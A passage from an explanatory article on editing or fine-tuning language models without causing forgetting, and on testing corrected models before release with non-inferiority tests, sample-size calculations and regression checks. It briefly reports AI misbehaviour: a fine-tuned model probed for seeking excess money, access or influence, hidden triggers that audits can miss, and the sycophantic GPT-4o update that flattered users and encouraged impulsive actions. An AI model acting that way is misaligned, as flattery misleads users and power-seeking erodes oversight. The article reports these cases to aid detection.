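| MEMIT | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 48.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
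| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.9% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| CrispEdit | 57.4% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

*CrispEdit* attributes AlphaEdit's losses to its cutoff. To leave enough room for the edits, AlphaEdit had to treat so many directions as unused that it no longer protected the old facts well.

CrispEdit also kept benchmark scores close to the original on two other datasets, but its edits were not always more successful. On WikiBigEdit, a set of facts from recent changes to Wikidata, it succeeded on 28.4% of questions without context, while AlphaEdit succeeded on 73.9%. With a question-answering context, CrispEdit was slightly ahead, at 77.0% against 72.9%. The benchmarks measure quality, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

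*CrispEdit* reports that its projection needed only 100 text samples to keep benchmark scores high, whereas fine-tuning without the projection lowered them sharply. This is encouraging for protecting broad skills, but 100 passages can't contain most of the facts a model knows.

### When can slopes or curvature bound forgetting?

The first-order rule from earlier estimates how a weight change affects the loss on another text. It can't be used to limit KL divergence from the original model, because that divergence is zero at the original weights and never negative. The original weights are therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the first-order estimate of the divergence is zero for any correction.

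For the ordinary loss on a reference text, the slope can be informative, but it becomes a bound only if the curvature is limited too. If the curvature never exceeds M anywhere between the old and new weights, then

change in loss ≤ g·Δθ + ½M‖Δθ‖²

where g is the gradient of that text's loss. Suppose that the correction is perpendicular to this gradient, so that g·Δθ is zero, and that the weights move a distance of 0.1. The loss can then rise by at most 0.05 nats if M is 10, but by up to 5 nats if M is 1,000. Perpendicular gradients alone therefore guarantee nothing. A useful bound needs a reliable value for M, which is very hard to establish for a network with billions of weights.

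Curvature at the original weights gives a better estimate of divergence, but it isn't a bound. In a choice between two tokens, if a correction moves the gap between their raw scores by s, the curvature estimate is ½p(1 − p)s², where p is the original probability of one token.

| Change in probability | Curvature estimate (nats) | Actual forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
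| From 50% to 90% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| From one in a million to 10% | 0.00007 | 0.105 |

The estimate works well for the small change and tolerably for the second, but in the last row it is too low by a factor of about 1,500. A token that the original model almost never generates contributes almost nothing to the curvature, so a method that measures curvature only at the start can miss a new fault completely.

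Recalculating the curvature during training reduces this problem. In a small image-classification experiment, *CrispEdit* recalculated it whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. For language models, it computed the curvature in advance and reused it, which is one reason 3,000 edits took about four minutes.

### Replaying old text

All of these methods except the plain weight limit need sample text. *Replay* mixes this text directly into the training data for the correction. The developers of most open models don't publish their training data, so others have to find a substitute.

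Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used passages from a public collection of web pages. They taught Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights five writing tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, with 1,000 examples per task. They trained the models with *LoRA*, an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In this study, the number of additional weights was less than 0.5% of the number of original weights.

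Even with such a small addition, the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 15.4 points, and the largest model forgot the most. After training, the model with 14 billion weights scored about 47, slightly below what the model with 1.5 billion weights scored before training. The number of weights a method trains is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour.

The next experiments used replay, a KL penalty, and both together. The penalty compares the new model with the original on the new task's own prompts. The table shows averages over tasks and model sizes.

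| Training method | Fall on general benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Replay, one passage per example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay and KL penalty, λ = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay prevented about two thirds of the forgetting with almost no loss of performance on the new task. More replay hardly helped, and the fall was still 4.9 points with seven passages per example. A strong KL penalty prevented nearly all the forgetting but also much of the learning, as expected when the penalty applies to the same prompts where the model is supposed to change.

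The results also show that penalizing forgetting doesn't guarantee a limit on it. With λ = 0.001 and no replay, the smallest model lost 5.1 points and the largest lost 11.9. A developer who had chosen λ on the smallest model would have seen more than twice the expected forgetting on the largest.

### KL or ordinary training on the replayed text?

A developer can use replayed text in two ways. Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in the passage. A KL penalty uses the passage only to compare the new model with the original, and penalizes differences between their probabilities at every token.

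Ordinary training on replayed text and a KL penalty towards the original model have different goals if people wrote the text. Suppose the original model gives two words a probability of 50% each, while the people who wrote the text use the first word 90% of the time. Ordinary training moves the model towards 90/10, a divergence of 0.51 nats from the original. The KL penalty keeps it at 50/50.

Marek and colleagues found that the choice between a KL penalty and ordinary training on replayed text can determine whether replay helps. They taught the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Meta hasn't published Llama's training data, so they replayed text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. With a KL penalty, the model lost almost none of its score on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. With ordinary training on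 the same text, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that ordinary training made the model learn a new body of text in addition to Verilog.

This seems to conflict with the results from Riemer and colleagues, who reduced forgetting by two thirds with ordinary training on substitute text. The studies differ in their models, tasks and replayed text, so it is unclear which difference matters. In both, though, a suitable KL penalty protected old abilities better than ordinary training on replayed text did.

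The two goals coincide if the original model wrote the passage itself. If P is the original model and Q the corrected one, then on average over texts from P,

E[−ln Q] = KL(P ‖ Q) + H(P)

The left side is the ordinary training loss. The correction can't change H(P), the entropy of the original model, so lowering the loss also lowers the divergence.

Ordinary training on the original model's text is still noisier than a KL penalty on the same text. If the original model splits its probability evenly between "park" and "beach" and happens to write "beach", ordinary training pushes "beach" up and "park" down. These pushes cancel out only when averaged over many texts. The KL penalty uses both words' probabilities at once, so it doesn't push either word up or down while the model still matches the original. Marek and colleagues attribute the better results of KL on self-generated text to this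 lower noise. However, to use the KL penalty, the developer needs the original model's probabilities as well as its text.

### Letting the model write its own replay text

A language model can generate its own replay text, but the choice of prompts determines which behaviour the limit covers. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (Bansal and Sanghavi, 2026) avoids this choice by giving the model only the marker that opens a new text and letting it write from there. If the resulting texts are a fair sample of the model's whole distribution, ordinary training on them penalises an unbiased estimate of the forward KL over whole texts.

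They tested this method while teaching mathematics to OLMo-1B and medicine to a version of Llama 8B trained to reason step by step. In both cases, it preserved old abilities better than penalizing distance from the old weights, averaging the old and new weights, or using LoRA. For OLMo-1B, whose pretraining data is public, it also worked better than replaying that data. The formula above suggests why, since ordinary training preserves the model's distribution only if the text comes from the model.

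Using the new task's prompts to generate replay text worked poorly because the replay text can contradict the correction. If the developer asks the outdated model who the prime minister is and trains on its reply, the replay example trains the model to answer "Keir" while the correction trains it to answer "Andy" to the same question.

An empty prompt reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. An outdated model will sometimes write about Prime Minister Starmer unprompted, and training on that text preserves the error. Old training data has the same problem, and Zhu and colleagues note that it is very difficult to find every mention of a changed fact in a large body of text. A developer should at least search any replay text for the target behaviour before using it.

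Studies disagree on whether self-generated text is useful. Riemer and colleagues couldn't get enough variety from it to make a meaningful difference. Marek and colleagues had the model generate text from an empty prompt and found that a KL penalty worked as well on that text as on text from OLMo 3. The way the text is generated may explain the disagreement, but nobody has compared the methods directly.

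Text from an empty prompt may also represent some abilities poorly. The Llama model that learned Verilog produced texts that began as a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. These resemble web pages, although people mostly use the model for conversation. Later tests covered knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether its conversations stayed the same. This matters because Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models tended to lose most in skills they had gained after pretraining. The reasoning model is more encouraging because its empty-prompt texts often contained "Wait", a habit from its later training.

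Replay also allows faster training. Without it, Marek and colleagues could reduce forgetting by taking smaller steps, but halving the step size doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, they could take large steps without much forgetting. But replay can't add capacity, so it doesn't help a model that has little left.

### Undoing unnecessary changes afterwards

A developer can try to reverse some of a corrected model's side effects after training. The simplest way is to average its weights with the original model's. This also undoes part of the correction, because averaging moves every changed weight back toward its original value by the same proportion.

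A more selective approach exchanges the two parts of the constrained problem:

minimise D, subject to L ≤ c

Training starts from the corrected model and moves its outputs back towards the original model's, while keeping the correction loss below a fixed level c. The developer doesn't need the old training data, because the original model can supply the old probabilities for any text.

According to the identity from Kim and colleagues' work, further training could in principle remove the unnecessary 1.10 nats of reverse KL from the model that replaced "stupid" by always writing "unclear", without bringing the insult back. The other 0.105 nats are unavoidable if the correction is to stay complete.

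For a real model, nobody knows this minimum for whole texts, so a developer can't tell whether the remaining divergence is necessary. The constraint also has to cover rephrasings and related questions. If it covers only "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the repair may restore Starmer's name in answers to "Who is the UK PM?".

### What the limit guarantees

A weight limit restricts how much every weight can change, but it doesn't set a definite limit on how much any output changes. An exact null-space projection guarantees that a layer gives the same output for every key in the sample. Most limits on outputs guarantee less, because they apply to an average, which can hide large changes on a few texts.

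A developer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each text, with its own weight α. Training then has to satisfy thousands of limits at once, which may make the correction impossible. A compromise is to group the texts by subject or type of request and set one limit per group, so that unchanged recipes can't offset large changes in medical answers.

Even separate limits apply only to the sampled texts. Expecting them to hold for new text means assuming that it resembles the sample. If the sample contains no questions about former prime ministers, a corrected model can satisfy every limit and still wrongly answer that Andy Burnham was prime minister in January 2026.

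## How is a limit on forgetting checked before the corrected model is used?

A limit built into training covers only the sampled text, so the developer should test the corrected model on new prompts before releasing it. The developer chooses the prompts, measures how much the original model varies from run to run, states the largest acceptable loss, runs the test and decides what to do with the result. The largest acceptable loss should be set before the test, because a developer who has seen the results can always choose a limit that the model meets.

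### Choosing the prompts

The best starting point is a random sample of the requests people send, because the results then apply to the other requests within a known margin of error. The developer should also test questions close to the target behaviour, which random samples rarely include. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of prompts and on new ones. Reusing prompts lets the developer compare versions, and new prompts can reveal problems that the fixed set misses.

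There is no reliable way to find the prompts whose answers are most likely to break, so a check can't reliably save computation by testing only those. Sheng and Lu tried to identify broken answers by the change in an answer's likelihood between two versions of a model. In four comparisons on programming tasks, this measure ranked a broken answer above an intact one 52% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

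The settings used in a check matter as much as the prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, three quarters of them subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked it unrelated questions about whether it would take more money, access or influence than its task required. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave acceptable replies only 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained entirely on correct medical answers, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A developer who tests only the default setting could miss a change of this size.

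### Measuring the original model against itself

Two runs of an unchanged model can have nearly the same score and still disagree on many prompts. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 judged 18 problems that each contained a flaw. It rejected 9 in one run and 8 in another, but reached the same verdict both times on only 11. If someone had corrected the model between the runs, they might have wrongly attributed the seven changed verdicts to the correction.

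Kaplan measures this noise by having each version of a model answer every question twice. Across 40 versions, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. Scores for the same model also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so a developer should run the original and corrected models on the same server.

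The language model that graded the replies caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models being tested, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better grading model.

### Stating the largest acceptable loss

A limit on forgetting can apply either to the share of prompts that get worse or to the *net loss*, which is that share minus the share that get better. Prompts that get better offset those that get worse only in the net loss.

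Statistics can't determine how much loss is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency faces the same problem when a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. In its guideline, the agency requires companies to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and cautions that no single rule covers every situation. Redwood's limit on lost story quality was a choice of this kind. A limit on KL divergence is harder to justify this way, because Pinsker's inequality gives useful guarantees only for very small divergences.

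### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between the two models' scores does not show that the correction did no harm. The starting assumption of a significance test is that nothing changed, and a model fails only if the data strongly contradict this assumption. With very few prompts, the data can hardly ever do so, so almost any model passes.

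A *non-inferiority test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the corrected model is worse by at least the limit. The model passes only if the data rule this out. The developer calculates a confidence interval for the change in score and checks that its lower end is above the largest allowed drop, such as −1 percentage point for a limit of one point. The table applies both tests to three invented results, using that limit on net loss. With the 90% intervals used there, a model whose true loss is at least the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

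| Prompts | Outcomes that differ between the models | Measured change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 0 | −3.7 to +3.7 | no | no |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0 | −0.5 to +0.5 | no | yes |
| 20,000 | 2% | −0.5 | −0.7 to −0.3 | yes | yes |

With 200 prompts, the models score the same, but the true loss could be more than three points. With 20,000 prompts, the correction has clearly caused some loss, but less than the limit allows.

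Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how often a developer would release a harmful model under two rules. In one example, the true loss is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A developer who releases the model unless the measured loss is significantly above the limit will release it 56% of the time. A developer who uses a non-inferiority test, which requires the measured loss to be significantly below the limit, will release it less than 0.1% of the time.

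In another simulation, a model had 32 skills, one of which had fallen by 0.022, slightly more than the limit of 0.02. With 512 examples per skill, the model passed the rule based on finding significant harm in 99.7% of trials, and passed the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The excess loss was so small that releasing this model would hardly matter. But the first rule also became more lenient as the number of skills grew, because testing more skills required stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms. With a single skill, the harmful model passed that rule 92.7% of the time.

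### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose the limit is that at most 0.1% of prompts may get worse. If exactly 0.1% do, the chance that none of n random prompts gets worse is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. So if a developer tests about 3,000 random prompts and none gets worse, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the limit holds. A developer who wants to allow one prompt in the test to get worse has to plan for about 4,700 prompts.

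Even a model that is within the limit will often fail this test. If a correction worsens the answers to 0.05% of prompts, which is half the limit, the corrected model has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 prompts without a failure. Random variation makes the test almost impossible to pass. If it makes 1% of an unchanged model's answers look worse, about 30 of the 3,000 prompts will count as failures. The test therefore suits requirements that a program can check exactly and that the original model always meets.

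For a limit on net loss, a non-inferiority test needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

prompts, where m is the limit and d is the share of prompts on which one model passes and the other fails. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to 80% *power*, which means that a correction with no net loss passes the test 80% of the time. For a limit of one percentage point, the developer needs about 6,200 prompts if 10% of outcomes differ and about 1,240 if 2% do. If the correction has really cost half a point, only half the margin remains, so the 10% case requires four times as many, or about 24,700.

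These figures apply when both models answer the same prompts. If each model answered a different random sample and passed 70% of it, the test would need about 26,000 prompts per model. Many published comparisons use far fewer prompts, and according to *evalci* (2026), a two-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

High-entropy text can require more test prompts because the outcome can depend on which continuation the model samples. Suppose every answer from an unchanged model has a 99% chance of passing. Two answers to the same prompt then have different outcomes about 2% of the time (2 × 0.99 × 0.01), and this random variation alone means the developer needs about 1,200 prompts. If the chance of passing is 95%, outcomes differ 9.5% of the time and the developer needs about 5,900. At 80%, the developer needs almost 20,000. Entropy adds noise only if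 it affects the outcome, so a prompt with thousands of possible stories adds none if all of them pass.

A developer can reduce the noise by averaging several answers per prompt. With five answers from each model, the 95% case needs about 1,200 prompts instead of 5,900. The total number of answers stays the same, so this helps mainly when good prompts are scarcer than computing time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 points. Pairing, which means comparing the models problem by problem, reduces it to 8 points. Pairing and averaging together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

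Averaging can't remove the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible questions. Wang found that this uncertainty was usually smaller than the noise from sampling answers. But all the data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of text.

Lowering the *temperature*, which makes sampling favour the most probable tokens, is a less useful way to reduce noise. In Wang's comparisons on a test of code understanding, the total noise was about the same at low and high temperatures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. A developer who does so is no longer testing the model as people use it.

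### Testing whether two sets of text come from the same model

Unlike these tests, a *two-sample test* doesn't need a definition of a good answer, because it only checks whether two sets of text could have come from the same distribution. In its main experiments, *Model Equality Testing* compares partial matches within each model's texts and between the two models' texts, as described earlier, using about ten continuations per model for each of 25 prompts. A developer can check whether chance could explain the result by shuffling the texts between the two groups many times and recalculating the result each time.

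With this many texts, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting changes such as compression. It also detected side effects of fine-tuning. After Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,000 examples of computer code, in a single pass with very small training steps, the test detected a change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

This sensitivity is a problem for checking a forgetting limit because almost any correction changes the distribution slightly, so with enough samples the test will reject even a harmless one. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the models are the same, since a power of 77.4% means it misses nearly a quarter of such changes.

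*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) allows for small changes by adding a tolerance. Its test first scores each text for one kind of behaviour, such as toxicity. It then uses a small neural network to place bets on how the two models' scores will differ, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. Each bet carries a charge that depends on the tolerance, so the stake tends to grow only if the models differ by more than the tolerance. The test reports a change when the stake reaches 20. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the chance of a false report is at most 5%, however long the test runs. The developer can therefore check the result after every batch and stop early.

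In one trial, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five groups of tasks unrelated to producing toxic text. They set the tolerance at the difference that changing only the sampling settings causes in the original model. The test detected all five fine-tuned versions and needed fewer samples to detect larger changes. The most toxic version was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a model that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less.

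Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that random prompts never activate, and that it needs a reliable scoring function. The test also starts by assuming that the change is within the tolerance, so failing to detect a larger change is weak evidence of safety, just as "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two models behave the same. A developer who wants to show that the change is small still needs a non-inferiority test.

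### Checking requirements instead of wording

A *regression test* checks that a new version of a program still does what the old one did. For a classifier, the developer can compare labels directly. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, take inputs that both versions label correctly, make a change that shouldn't affect the label, such as adding spaces, and count how often each version keeps the same label. In one case, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 inputs that both versions labelled correctly, the share that kept the same label after spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

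Comparing generated text word for word would flag too many harmless differences. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write the same program ten times with greedy decoding. The six different versions it wrote all passed the same 28 tests. A regression suite for generated text should therefore check whether the output meets requirements, such as that code runs, a summary includes the correct dose, or the model refuses a dangerous request.

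Each requirement needs its own check, because a model can meet one requirement and still fail another. Jacopin also gave several models example tests to keep in the code they wrote. Claude 3 Haiku kept them all, Claude 3.5 Haiku deleted them all, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept them. A test suite that only ran the finished code would not have detected the missing tests.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar lapses in a small manual comparison of Claude versions. Some versions added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required structured data varied more. One function Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, but with only two runs, the difference could also be ordinary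 sampling variation.

A coarser check records the kind of response the model gives. *RADE* counts how often an update changes a response from one kind to another, such as from an answer to a refusal or a referral to a human. The developer can use these changes to decide which responses to read, though not every change is a failure. *RADE* also checks correctness, because the count misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one.

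### What an average can hide

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B to judge whether statements about 13 demographic groups were toxic. They then trained it on one of three question-answering tasks and measured how much accuracy it lost on the toxicity task. In all three cases, accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims.

| Later training | Average loss | Loss on statements about Muslims |
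|---|---|---|
| School science | 6.9 points | 14.3 points |
| Common sense, multiple choice | 4.0 points | 8.8 points |
| Common sense, yes or no | 38.1 points | 48.1 points |

A model trained on school science would meet a 10-point limit on average forgetting but exceed that limit by more than 4 points for this group. Some group would do worst even by chance, but the groups ranked fairly similarly across the later tasks, which suggests a real pattern. All the comparisons used the same toxicity task, though, so they don't show whether the same groups would do worst on a different one.

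Kaplan found that an overall score can hide changes in the same way. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, although two of the seven had clearly changed.

As in training, the developer can set a separate limit for each group or behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove that testing every limit doesn't require a stricter confidence level for each test, since a harmful model must pass the test for the group it harms. But a harmless model is more likely to fail at least one test when there are more of them. If each of 13 independent tests has 80% power, a correction that changes no group's average has a 5% chance of passing them all. To raise that chance to 80% with a one-point limit and 10% of outcomes differing, the developer needs about 14,200 prompts per group, or 184,000 in total. With a five-point limit, about 570 per group are enough.

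### Wear on the test set

A test set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models that all slightly exceeded the limit, and tested each on the same number of examples with a permitted error rate of 5% per test. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials, so a developer who released any model that passed would nearly always have released one that exceeded the limit. Dividing the permitted error rate by 100 reduced the 97.5% to 3.0%. The candidates' results were independent in this simulation, whereas successive versions of one correction would resemble one another, so repeated testing would probably raise the error rate by less.

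Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found that when the same data were used to select and judge updates to conventional classifiers, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that seemed to gain half a percentage point or less. Using separate data to select and to judge each update, and requiring clear evidence of a minimum gain, reduced the overall share to 1.7% or less. Nobody has repeated this experiment with text generators, but the statistical problem doesn't depend on the kind of model.

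The developer should therefore use one set of prompts freely while working on the correction, and keep another for a single final test. If the model fails and the developer changes it, the next final test needs new prompts.

Small losses can also add up over several corrections. If each version may be one point worse than the last, the tenth can be ten points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the same original model prevents this.

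### Deciding whether to release the model

If the corrected model fails the check, the safest choice is to keep using the original. Zhang and colleagues build this into their procedure, and in a small test on handwritten digits it rejected every update, including some that were more accurate on average. With only 35 to 37 examples per digit and a three-point limit, the test could not have shown even a good update to be safe. An inadequate test can therefore leave the original model's fault uncorrected, even when it also prevents harm.

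Some release rules are much more permissive. By default, *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) estimates the risk that a new version is worse by a margin of three points. It blocks the release if this risk is 80% or more, and sends it to a person for review if the risk is between 50% and 80%. A version with a 45% risk would be released without review, although the paper calls the approach conservative. A non-inferiority test would require far stronger evidence that the new version is not worse by that margin.

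Sometimes the warning comes from people rather than a measurement. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check.

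OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

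The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a release, even when nobody can measure them precisely and user trials look good.
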